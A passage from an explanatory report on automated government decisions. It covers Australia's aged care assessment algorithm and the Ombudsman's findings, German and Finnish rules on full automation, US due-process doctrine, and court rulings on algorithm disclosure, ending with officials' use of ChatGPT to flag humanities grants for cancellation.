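Reviewers changed 24 per cent of the decisions in this list, or 59 per cent of those on which they ruled. The second figure does not measure the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have had a bad result.

The successful reviews do not necessarily show that the algorithm was at fault either. A reviewer has to follow the same rules as the delegate, so they can presumably change the level only by correcting an answer or having someone repeat the assessment. If a person's answers are accurate but the algorithm gives them too little weight, a review would not change their level.

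### The Senate's bill and the minister's alternative

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation into complaints about the tool in April. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that he was not examining the algorithm itself. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed his inquiry and called for human oversight, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight.

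In June the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to do so. The Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it, and the Senate passed it on 2 July despite Labor's opposition. The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) said the algorithm consistently underrated people's needs, including those of people with motor neurone disease. Ageing Australia, an industry body, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results. Care providers have an interest in finding such cases because they earn more when their clients get more funding, but the examples may still be valid.

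Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that the bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result if she believed the tool had underrated someone's needs or priority. Such an override could only raise spending. Moving 5,000 people up one level each year would cost between A$26.5 million and A$100 million annually, which is small compared with the A$44 billion aged care budget. The government is probably more worried that assessors would raise the level for many more than 5,000 people. Assessors meet the person and her family but aren't responsible for funding the care, and under the old system some approved the highest level in more than half of cases. The government could limit the cost and still allow overrides by capping the share of results each assessment organisation could raise, or by auditing organisations that raised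 unusually many.

The bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. Labor moved to shut down debate there, Aged Care Insite reported. But on the day of the Senate vote, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a mechanism of his own, to be developed over the winter. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee a human review, according to Egan (2026) in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

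The department also gave assessors a way to edit completed assessments. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* criticised this as inefficient. Editing lets assessors correct a wrongly ticked box, but it could also tempt an assessor who is convinced that a man belongs at level 5 to change his answers until the algorithm assigns that level. That would override the tool in practice without recording any reasons, and it would leave false data in the records that the department uses to improve the tool.

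On 16 October the government announced its review route for exceptional cases, and parliament then approved it. From 11 January 2027 an assessor can advise that the tool does not suit someone with complex conditions. If a delegate in the department agrees, the person gets what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach".

### What the Ombudsman found

In a report published on 26 October, Anderson concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives his main reasons. Assessors had no legal power to replace a result they thought clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how the tool turned answers into results. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he could not yet tell whether outside experts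 could use it to reproduce an assessment. He also found that the trials and consultations the department relied on concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The ombudsman also found that the department had launched the system without a meaningful risk assessment. The department did not enforce the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations, or check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which relays the *Guardian*'s account. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. These failings matter more when nobody can override the result, because an unqualified assessor's wrong answer goes straight into the calculation. The department pays the assessment organisations A$1.5 billion over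 five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

Anderson also found that the department had not met two recommendations of the Royal Commission on Robodebt. One was to provide a route to review and plain-language explanations, and to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions, though it is harder to blame a single department for the lack of one. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, had already compared the tool with Robodebt, and Ruston made the comparison again after the report. Both schemes were secretive and poorly prepared, but the aged care algorithm has the legal basis that Robodebt's income averaging lacked.

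He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports him saying that many of the results in question were inappropriate, but his evidence came from complaints, not from a sample of all assessments. In one complaint, a family said that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten or eleven months. Her case shows that the priority algorithm can produce a result few clinicians would defend, but not how often it does.

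He concluded more generally that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This is a claim about normative legitimacy, and it doesn't depend on the error rate. Even if the algorithm turned out to be accurate, people would have had no good reason to trust it in October 2026, because the department had not published enough for anyone to check.

The missing evidence may come from an independent review of both algorithms, which the government expects to publish in the first half of 2027. A convincing review would include a blind check of a random sample of cases, like the one suggested earlier for Lund's agency. At least two clinicians would have to judge each case, because the government itself argues that clinicians disagree.

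### The government's reply

Rae accepted six of the ten recommendations, and said that the department accepted the others at least in principle. He did not adopt the main one, a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) quotes him as saying that escalation and override were "importantly different", though he thought the government's approach consistent with the Ombudsman's. The proposals differ mainly in who can act and on what grounds:

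| Proposal | Who could depart from the result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, July 2026 | A qualified assessor | The tool has underrated needs or priority |
| Government's review route, from January 2027 | A delegate in the department, on an assessor's advice | Complex conditions that the tool cannot properly assess |
| Ombudsman, October 2026 | An assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests |

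The government's route would probably help the woman with the neurological disease. It would do little for someone with arthritis and poor balance whom the algorithm places one level too low, because the tool can assess those conditions but produces the wrong result. Cases of this second kind may be far more common.

Rae also argued that the new system was faster, with a median wait for an assessment of under a month, compared with up to ten months before. This compares a typical wait now with the longest waits then. The audit office gives an average of 53.5 days for October 2025, just before the change, so the improvement is probably real but much smaller than he implied. The ban on overrides can explain little of the improvement, since an assessor still has to do the interview.

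He maintained that there had "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. A person does conduct the interview, but Anderson objected to what happens afterward.

The Senate committee that had been examining Support at Home since November 2025 published an interim report in November 2026. The committee made 19 recommendations and asked the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms during assessments, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Labor's senators reserved their comments for the final report, now due in November 2027.

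The committee also heard that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June, and that over 6,400 had died while waiting. Overrides would not shorten this queue, and if the number of places is fixed, moving one person up moves another down. The MP Rebekha Sharkie told parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the previous financial year, which weakens the argument that money is too tight for overrides. Rae put the underspend down to providers' limited capacity.

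### The disability scheme

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled Australians, is moving in the same direction. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a plan for computer-guided tools that would generate a person's budget after an assessment of support needs, and reports that many people fear "robo-planning". In 2026 the government followed with a bill to amend the scheme's legislation, called Securing the NDIS for Future Generations (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Revised Explanatory Memorandum*).

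The amendments allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which call for judgement. Deciding whether any other work would suit Maria Lund is evaluative, whereas adding up her payments has one right answer. The aged care rules avoid the issue by presenting the funding level as a calculation, but that calculation still relies on judgements that experts made once, for everybody, when they set the score for each answer.

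Naming the judgement openly lets parliament debate whether a machine should make it. It also removes a possible legal objection, that a statute requiring someone's opinion cannot mean a program's output. Disabled people would then depend on whatever review the scheme offers. The aged care dispute suggests that reviewers need the power to correct answers and also to set a different budget when the answers are right but the result is wrong.

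### Why the dispute went to parliament

The press accounts of the Ombudsman's and the committee's reports mention no lawsuit against the aged care tool, and it is unclear whether anyone has started one. The main complaint would be hard to pursue in court. Robodebt broke existing law, but an assessor who refuses to change a level 3 to a level 4 is following it, so a judge might have to uphold the result even if they thought it absurd.

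A claimant could argue instead that the rules go beyond what the Act allows, or that the department did not follow them. Anderson gave lawyers some encouragement when he wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created. A claimant could also rely on the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich*, which treats a decision as the product of a mental process, because Atkinson described a delegate who thinks about the answers but never about the level. None of these arguments would by itself give the claimant more care.

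The Ombudsman suited the people affected better than a court in some ways, because he could investigate without a claimant who had money, a lawyer and years to spare, which few frail people waiting for home care have. He could also examine staff qualifications and contract management, which a court reviewing one person's classification would probably never reach. But he could only recommend changes, whereas a judge in Arkansas suspended the formula for seven claimants within weeks of their lawsuit. A year after Australia's tool took effect, assessors still could not change a funding level, although pressure from the Ombudsman and the Senate had helped to produce a partial explanation of the algorithm, a narrow review route and a promised independent review.

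## Fully automated decisions that courts and the public accept

In Germany, software can assess a person's income tax without an official reading the return. A taxpayer with an unusual case can explain it in a free-text box on the form, and the return then goes to an official. Australia's aged care assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm that sets a person's funding does not use them. German tax assessment is at least as automated as the Australian tool, yet it has caused much less public dispute.

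### Letters, traffic lights and tax returns

Reading handwritten addresses was one of the US government's first non-military uses of machine learning, according to Coglianese. He classifies the software's reading as a default that a person can override, though presumably no one reconsiders it for most letters. A mistake usually delays a letter by a few days, and whoever receives it wrongly can return it. Coglianese and Lai suggest that the Postal Service could tolerate a few more sorting errors if software made sorting much cheaper, but they would not accept more errors for the same reason when looking for safety risks on offshore oil rigs.

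Los Angeles uses machine learning to analyse traffic and switch its signals in the pattern that should reduce congestion most. Nobody approves each change, yet drivers must obey it, so Coglianese calls this "effectively a robotic rulemaking system". Poor timing delays a driver by a minute or two. Showing green in two crossing directions could kill someone, but the software can safely optimise the timing because American signal cabinets contain a separate, much simpler monitor that sets the junction to flashing lights if that happens.

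A tax bill matters more because it is a binding decision about money. German tax offices may issue one automatically unless the case gives an official a reason to handle it, such as an entry in the return's free-text box. The software that picks out returns for checking must also send officials enough randomly chosen cases, which can expose errors the software misses. A taxpayer who disagrees can object free of charge within a month, and the tax office must then re-examine the whole case.

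### Section 35a in Germany

Most other German agencies need specific legal permission to fully automate a decision. Ludwigs and Velling note that section 35a has been part of the country's Administrative Procedure Act since 1 January 2017. Under its single sentence, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an agency may issue an administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case) entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

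An agency has discretion when the law lets it choose the outcome, such as when it *may* order an owner to remove an illegal building. It has a margin of assessment when courts accept, within limits, its judgement on an open question, such as the mark for a state examination. A vague legal term alone does not create such a margin, because German courts usually decide for themselves whether an agency applied the term correctly. A German law could therefore probably let software decide whether other work would suit Maria Lund, and section 35a would not stop a designer from reducing that question to a fifteen-point threshold.

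The broadcasting fee, which nearly every German household pays, is a simpler case. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows regional broadcasters to issue fee notices automatically where there is no discretion or margin of assessment. Many Germans resent the fee and some have sued over it, but they have mostly objected to paying for public broadcasting, not to the automated notices.

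An agency that automates decisions must still establish the facts. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, one of Germany's state parliaments, copied section 35a and a rule that an agency using automatic means must consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automatic process would miss. Most of the states have adopted section 35a, according to Guckelberger's *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024). Social security law gives agencies more freedom. A benefits agency, like a tax office, may choose to automate any decision that gives no reason for an official to step in. The federal government's modernisation plan includes a legal basis for fully automated decisions, according to the industry association Bitkom, so more agencies may soon have similar freedom.

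### Finland's 2023 rules

The Finnish Tax Administration had been automating routine tax decisions for years when a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that the practice lacked a proper legal basis and left no official clearly responsible. Her objection applied whether or not the assessments were correct. Finland later passed legislation on automated decisions.

The government proposed general legislation in September 2022. It covered only fully automated decisions by rule-based systems, which apply rules that people have written, according to Hirvonen (2023). Parliament approved it on 23 February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May with an 18-month transition for existing systems, as Varma's *Automated decision-making* records. A decision counts as automated if software concludes the case and no person reviews and approves the result (Job Market Finland's *Instructions and support*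 gives the definition). An agency has to meet several conditions:

- Software may decide only matters that need no case-by-case assessment, and an official handles the rest.
- The agency must adopt a separate decision for each use of automation, explaining the grounds and the laws that apply.
- It must tell people when software has decided their case.
- Anyone who receives a negative decision can ask for an administrative review.

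The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* describes how agencies apply these safeguards. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says that it uses no learning systems for automated decisions. Since January 2024, Finnish Customs has let software resolve a request for review that contains a new claim or new evidence, but only by approving it. Any refusal must come from a customs official.

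At PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, a decision does not count as automated if the computer drafts it and an officer handles it. That is sensible if the officer checks the draft. But if she merely accepts it, as Dutch student grant officials once did, the applicant can lose the notice and other safeguards that she would have had if the decision had been fully automated.

Two researchers who read every statement submitted on the Finnish legislation concluded that officials had drafted it on the administration's terms, according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*. As the title suggests, easy correction can leave citizens responsible for finding errors. A right to review helps only people who notice the error and have the time and confidence to complain, so an agency also needs checks that do not depend on complaints,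 such as the random selection in German tax offices.

### What the accepted systems have in common

| Decision | What settles it | Usual cost of an error | How someone can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a letter (US) | The written address | A few days' delay | A postal worker or the recipient redirects it |
| Changing a traffic light (Los Angeles) | Current traffic | A longer wait | The lights change again |
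| Assessing income tax (Germany) | The return and other tax records | Money, which the office can refund | A note on the return, or a free objection |
| Granting a customs review request (Finland) | The customer's claim and evidence | Mostly borne by the state | An official takes any case that software cannot approve |

When courts and the public accept fully automated decisions, the software mostly works from the facts that matter to the decision. Simple rules and official records are not enough. The schemes in Michigan and Australia had both, but their records covered a quarter or a year, while the decisions legally depended on earnings in each week or fortnight.

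Courts and the public are also more likely to accept fully automated decisions if the agency bears the consequences of errors. Austria already assesses some taxes and pays family allowance without waiting for an application, according to Austrian Parliament documents on a draft law that would give fully automated decisions a general legal basis. The sums can matter a great deal to a family, but few people will sue over a payment they are entitled to. But automatic payments are harmless only if the agency limits what it later reclaims, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed.

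Red-light cameras are a partial counterexample. The rule is clear, the owner can look at the photograph, and the fine is small and refundable. Yet Houston voters chose to remove their city's cameras in 2010, and in 2015 the Missouri Supreme Court struck down a St Louis ordinance that required car owners to prove they had not been driving. The camera had identified the car, but the offence depended on who was driving. Police officers usually check the photographs before American cities send out fines, so full automation cannot explain the opposition. Many drivers suspect that cities use the cameras to raise revenue.

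A lack of lawsuits is also weak evidence that people accept a system. There is no inventory of automated decisions that would show what share of the clear, checkable and reversible ones caused trouble. These shared features are a plausible explanation of acceptance, but one based on only a handful of examples.

### Why US law has no general bar

Few of these accepted systems use machine learning to decide what a person is owed. Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that US agencies could lawfully use machine learning even for such decisions, and would "likely face little difficulty" in fitting it within existing constraints. Coglianese's later report examines the main legal doctrines.

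Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may delegate rulemaking power only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The Supreme Court has accepted principles as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity", and an algorithm needs a far more exact objective before it can run. Courts are stricter when Congress gives power to private firms, which may serve their own interests. Coglianese replies that software has no interests of its own. Both points have merit, but an exact objective does not satisfy the doctrine if the agency's designers chose it without guidance from Congress, and a contractor who writes the code may still have interests of their own.

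He expects few equal protection challenges to succeed, because a claimant must usually prove that the federal government discriminated intentionally, and it is hard to tell how a learning algorithm used a variable such as race. This forecast may be accurate, but it offers little reassurance to people the system harms, since a court might be unable to detect discrimination even if it occurred.

Due process is the doctrine that matters most in a case like Lund's. Suppose her agency reviews 10,000 disability benefits a year. Officials wrongly end 600 of them, and software would wrongly end 400. Someone who wrongly loses the benefit misses $3,000 on average before an appeal restores it. The *Mathews* factors would then apply as follows:

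- **Private interest:** Lund would lose the same $3,000 whoever made the mistake.
- **Risk of error:** The software makes 200 fewer mistakes, which saves claimants $600,000.
- **Government's interest:** If an official's review costs $150 and the software's costs $10, the agency saves $1.4 million.

The comparison favors the software, as Coglianese expects, but a court must also consider extra safeguards. Suppose the agency first sent each person a letter with its provisional finding and had an official read any reply, at an average cost of $20 a case. If this halved the errors to 200, it would save claimants another $600,000 at a cost of $200,000. The agency would then have a strong case for using the software with the letter, but a weak one for using it alone. Courts rarely quantify these factors, but an agency that justifies its software as more accurate should have the figures.

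It also needs figures for different kinds of claimant. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 people have illnesses that come and go, and that the software handles these badly:

| Who decides | Wrong among 9,000 steady conditions | Wrong among 1,000 fluctuating conditions | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 540 (6%) | 60 (6%) | 600 |
| Software | 180 (2%) | 220 (22%) | 400 |
| Software, with officials taking the fluctuating conditions | 180 (2%) | 60 (6%) | 240 |

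A court that looked only at the average would approve the software, even though it makes a person with a fluctuating illness nearly four times as likely to lose the benefit wrongly. Sending those cases to officials works better than either alternative. German tax offices and Finnish agencies already divide their work in a similar way, which depends on recognising the cases that need a person.

The evidence that Coglianese cites for machine learning's accuracy mostly comes from tasks other than deciding benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses it to assign 81 per cent of the codes that classify workplace injuries, and it is more accurate on average than a trained coder, but the codes don't determine anyone's rights. Researchers estimated that an algorithm could cut jailing before trial by about 42 per cent without increasing crime, but they calculated this from past cases. Neither result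 would show a court how accurately software could decide whether to end someone's disability benefits.

### The thermometer

A more accurate system may still be hard to explain, because machine learning finds patterns without showing what causes them. Coglianese points out that when an inspector fines a food processor for keeping perishable food too warm, the agency has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but not explain exactly how it works. An agency could likewise describe the type of algorithm, its objective and its data, and then show that it works as designed. US courts already defer to agencies on complex machinery and mathematics, and he expects them to do the same for machine learning.

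The thermometer comparison works best when the software measures something that people can check independently. If a program finds black lung disease in a miner's X-ray, specialists can read the same image. But no independent measurement can show whether Lund could do other work. If the agency refuses her, she may never try such a job, so the agency may not learn whether the software was right. A thermometer also measures the quantity that the food rule limits, whereas a points score is a proxy for the answer to the legal question.

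The standard is demanding if taken seriously. Idaho's disability formula would have failed it, and COMPAS in Wisconsin might have failed it too if the score had determined the sentence.

Judges could also defer to an agency without requiring much proof. The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* argues that US administrative law sometimes rewards agencies for using opaque and potentially biased tools, because outsiders struggle to challenge a tool when they cannot tell how it works. The essay covers environmental and health rules, where companies and campaign groups can hire experts. A benefits claimant is in a weaker position, so the problem could well be worse in benefits cases.

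### Citron's objection, and the argument from expertise

American administrative law generally gives people a hearing when an agency decides their own case and a chance to comment when it makes a rule for everyone. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that software does both jobs at once without the safeguards of either, because programmers alter rules as they turn them into code. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

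She also thought that the *Mathews* test was badly suited to comparing the cost of examining a program with the benefit of correcting all its mistakes. Suppose an expert would charge $60,000 to find out why the software misjudges fluctuating illnesses. A court probably wouldn't order that to protect one claimant's $3,000. But if the fault affects 220 people a year, they lose $660,000 between them, and one examination could help most of them. Powell's focus on the generality of cases arguably allows a judge to count these claimants together, which would meet her objection.

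Coglianese would also let the public question design choices through advisory committees, peer review and comment periods, which narrows his disagreement with Citron. He thinks existing procedures can do this, while Citron wanted new ones, including public testing of systems and a ban on automating policies that had not been through public rulemaking. The Arkansas case partly supports both. Existing law stopped the state's home care formula because the state had not given proper public notice, but by then the formula had been cutting people's hours for more than a year.

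Citron and Ryan Calo, another law professor, made a broader argument in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislators give agencies power partly because officials have expertise and can respond flexibly to new circumstances. An agency weakens that reason for trusting it when it relies on software its staff cannot understand or adjust. Better accuracy figures would not fully answer this objection, because it concerns the agency's normative legitimacy. The argument is strong against Australia's aged care department, which the Ombudsman thought might not understand its own legal framework. It has little force against automatic tax assessments, because applying a tax rate to a salary does not require an expert's flexible judgement.

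### Whether people are owed a human decision

Some critics go further and say people have a right to a human decision, an idea that Article 22 of the GDPR partly adopts. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered whether such a right could be justified by accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of individual reasoning, or wider harms to society. He concluded that none of these justified a general right, and that in some circumstances "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might be the better option" (quoted by Coglianese).

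In statistics, a system is calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that about 70 per cent of the people given a 70 per cent chance of qualifying do qualify. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and discrimination. It needs this broader scope because calibration alone would not have settled the dispute over COMPAS and race.

His reply is strong where human decisions are poor. When judges differ as widely as those who hear US disability claims, the outcome of a human decision can depend on which judge is assigned. In the example above, the software makes a third as many mistakes as officials when a claimant's condition is steady, but claimants with fluctuating illnesses would do better with an official. Giving everyone the same right would therefore harm one of the two groups.

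The reply is weaker for people whose circumstances the designers never foresaw. Lund's doctor might explain by phone that Lund can stand for an hour on some days but must then lie down for two. A caseworker can ask how that would affect her in a job, but software that records only whether she can stand for an hour will miss it, however well its designers calibrated it on other people's answers. Letting her explain this to an official who can change the result would meet much of the objection without requiring a human to decide every claim from the start.

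Mercy is harder to automate. Designers can write leniency into a program, perhaps for a first speeding offence, but only for reasons they think of in advance. Some people would consider this fairer, since an official's leniency can reflect prejudice. Accuracy figures can't settle whether the state should leave room for unplanned mercy, because that depends on what the rules should allow.

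## The explanations and disclosure that courts require

Suppose software denies Maria Lund a disability benefit because she scored twelve points and needed fifteen. She could ask the agency for the answers it recorded about her, its rules for turning them into points, its reasons for refusing her, or the program's source code. Each would help her find a different kind of mistake.

| What the agency discloses | A mistake it could reveal |
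|---|---|
| The inputs | The hospital record belongs to another patient with the same name |
| The logic | The scale gives no points for having to lie down after standing |
| The source code | The program ignores the answer about lifting when a form arrives by post |
| The reasons for this decision | Nobody considered her doctor's letter |

An explanation of the points scale would not reveal a programming error, and Lund would need an expert to understand the code. Giving reasons can be enough if an official really weighed the evidence. In *Loomis*, the court let the maker of COMPAS keep its formula secret because Loomis had seen his answers and the judge gave other grounds for the sentence.

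### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. The software company SAS calculated the scores. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), SAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. If a class fell 3 points short of the average and the standard error was 1.5, the teacher's score was −2.00, which counted as "below". With the same standard error, a shortfall of 3.03 points gave −2.02, or "well below".

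In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal that at least 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective would leave. Only 20 to 25 per cent did in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

The teachers' union sued, and the judge, Stephen Smith, found that nobody outside SAS could verify a score. SAS withheld its code from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the results, and admitted that teachers could not reproduce them. Even the union's expert, who had much more access than a teacher would, failed to reproduce them. Correcting one teacher's data would have meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's score. A teacher therefore could not be sure that her own score was right without the data on all the others.

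Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for using cocaine. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeal court found that this denied them due process. Smith thought the teachers had the stronger case, because a drug test detects a substance by an accepted method, while experts disagreed about whether students' test results could measure a teacher's effectiveness.

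The district argued that the score was only "one factor" at a dismissal hearing. Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score that the district used to identify ineffective teachers. In a footnote, he contrasted *Loomis* as a case in which the score did not determine the outcome. But he did not want to force SAS to publish its code. If an agency bases high-stakes decisions on a secret method that due process does not allow, he wrote, the right remedy is to drop the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

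He rejected the claims that the scores were irrational, too vague or a breach of equal protection, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Under this reasoning, a crude measure that people can check can survive a legal challenge that might defeat a better one they can't check.

The ruling let the due process claim go to trial without deciding it, and the two sides settled that October. The district paid $237,000 in legal fees. According to the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, but according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), it agreed to stop using the method. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

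### Dutch nitrogen permits and Italian teaching posts

The Dutch government used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or road would deposit on protected nature areas. Environmental groups challenged livestock farm permits that relied on it. In May 2017 the Council of State ruled that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and on its own initiative. Otherwise objectors could not tell whether a permit was worth challenging, and would face the government in court at a disadvantage.

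The duty to disclose covers the inputs and the logic, and it applies before anyone sues, so objectors do not have to know what to ask for. The Dutch Supreme Court followed the same reasoning in 2018 in a case about automated property valuations for local tax, where the sums are usually modest.

Italy's education ministry used software to assign posts to teachers hired under a 2015 school reform. The software sent some of them to provinces far from home and gave the posts they wanted to lower-ranked colleagues. In April 2019 the Council of State ruled for a group of these teachers because the ministry could not explain the results. The judges treated the algorithm as an administrative act, which people must be able to understand. The ministry had to disclose who designed it, how they did so, what priorities it applied and which data it used. It also had to translate the formula into the legal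 rule behind it.

In further rulings that December, the same court held that people are entitled to know when software decides their case and how the software works. A human must also be able to check the result and reject it, and the software must not discriminate. The judges dismissed the software makers' confidentiality claims, reasoning that a company whose product is used to exercise public power accepts the transparency this requires.

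The courts relied on explanation and human control rather than limiting automation to decisions without discretion, as German law generally does. The evidence on overrides suggests that this may be the weaker protection. If a ministry has thousands of teachers to place before term starts, an official with the power to reject a posting will rarely have time to find a better one.

### Explaining a result without the formula

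A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She asked how the check worked. The GDPR gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions covered by Article 22. Since *SCHUFA*, those decisions can include a score that another firm relies on heavily.

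In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

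Lund's agency could give such an explanation in one sentence. If her record had shown that she could not lift five kilos, she would have scored fifteen points and received the benefit. She could then check that entry and ask her doctor to correct it. But she wouldn't learn whether lifting should be worth three points, or whether the scale worked badly for people with fluctuating illnesses. An agency could give every claimant an accurate explanation of this kind even if its program discriminates.

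The Court also held that a trade secret does not automatically justify withholding an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy in that case. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that generally excluded access whenever a trade secret was at risk. This procedure would have helped the Wisconsin justices, who never learned how COMPAS used gender, because a judge can examine a formula without publishing it.

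### The source code of Spain's energy subsidy tool

Spain subsidises the electricity bills of vulnerable households. According to FSFE (2026), a group that promotes free software, existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018, and a program called BOSCO then checked whether they still qualified. Thousands of people reportedly lost the subsidy because of errors in the program. Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018.

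The national transparency council told the government to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Two courts agreed, according to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). They accepted that the state owned the copyright, and they accepted a government technical report warning that attackers could find unknown weaknesses in the code and use them to reach connected databases. Those databases record, among other things, who has a disability and who has suffered gender violence.

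The government's lawyers also argued that the program was only a tool. They said that anyone it wrongly refused could challenge the refusal in court, where a judge would apply the subsidy law regardless of what the software had done. This is a fair answer for a household that sues, but few people would go to court over a discount on their electricity bill. One expert who finds an error in the code can help everyone it affects.

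In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. Spanish courts treat access to public information as a constitutional right, though not a fundamental one, and allow only limits that are justified and proportionate in each case. Civio (2025) reports that the judges did not accept intellectual property or national security as absolute limits. Civio had offered to accept only the lines that decide who qualifies, so that it could compare them with the law's criteria. An agency worried about attackers could release those lines first, while it fixes weaknesses elsewhere in the program.

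*El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) generalizes from the case, arguing that public algorithms should be as open as regulations because they too settle decisions in advance. The argument fits BOSCO well, and also the Dutch grants software, whose designers wrote their own reading of the travel-expenses rules into the program. It fits machine learning less well, because the code of a program that learned from past cases may show only how it learned. Outsiders would also need the finished model and probably the data.

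### Reasoned decisions under US federal law

The US Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside federal agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. The Supreme Court explained the test in 1983, in a case about an agency that had dropped a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. An agency must examine the relevant data, give a satisfactory explanation for what it does, and consider every important aspect of the problem. Judges consider the reasons the agency gave at the time, not reasons its lawyers offer later.

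Courts usually defer to agencies on technical models, which have to simplify, but the agency must explain its assumptions and method and defend them if challenged. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' hours because the regulator had not let the public comment on the method behind its crash-risk model and had not adequately explained parts of that method.

The same test could apply to a federal agency that used software to decide disability claims. In the earlier example, the software wrongly ended benefits for 22 per cent of people with fluctuating illnesses. If the agency knew this and still used the software for those cases without explaining why, a court could well find that it had ignored an important aspect of the problem, even if the software was more accurate on average.

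Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that many agencies would fail the test because they buy machine learning as if it were office equipment. Whoever builds the system chooses what it predicts and which errors matter more. The agency may never consider these choices, and the public has no say in them because purchasing is largely exempt from the procedures for making policy. They cite a study that requested records about six programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied both its algorithm and details of how the algorithm was developed, and most agencies did not have this information.

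This helps explain why Houston could not defend its scores and Wisconsin could not tell its courts how COMPAS used gender. An agency cannot disclose information its vendor never gave it, so its contract has to give it access to that information. The Act does not cover state or city agencies, but states have similar laws.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds scholarship, archives and public education. Court records confirm that ChatGPT played a part. Justin Fox used it to look for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to McMahon (2026) in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Fox worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, and had no experience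 in making grants.

Fox gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters. Government lawyers admitted that Fox had not defined DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes.

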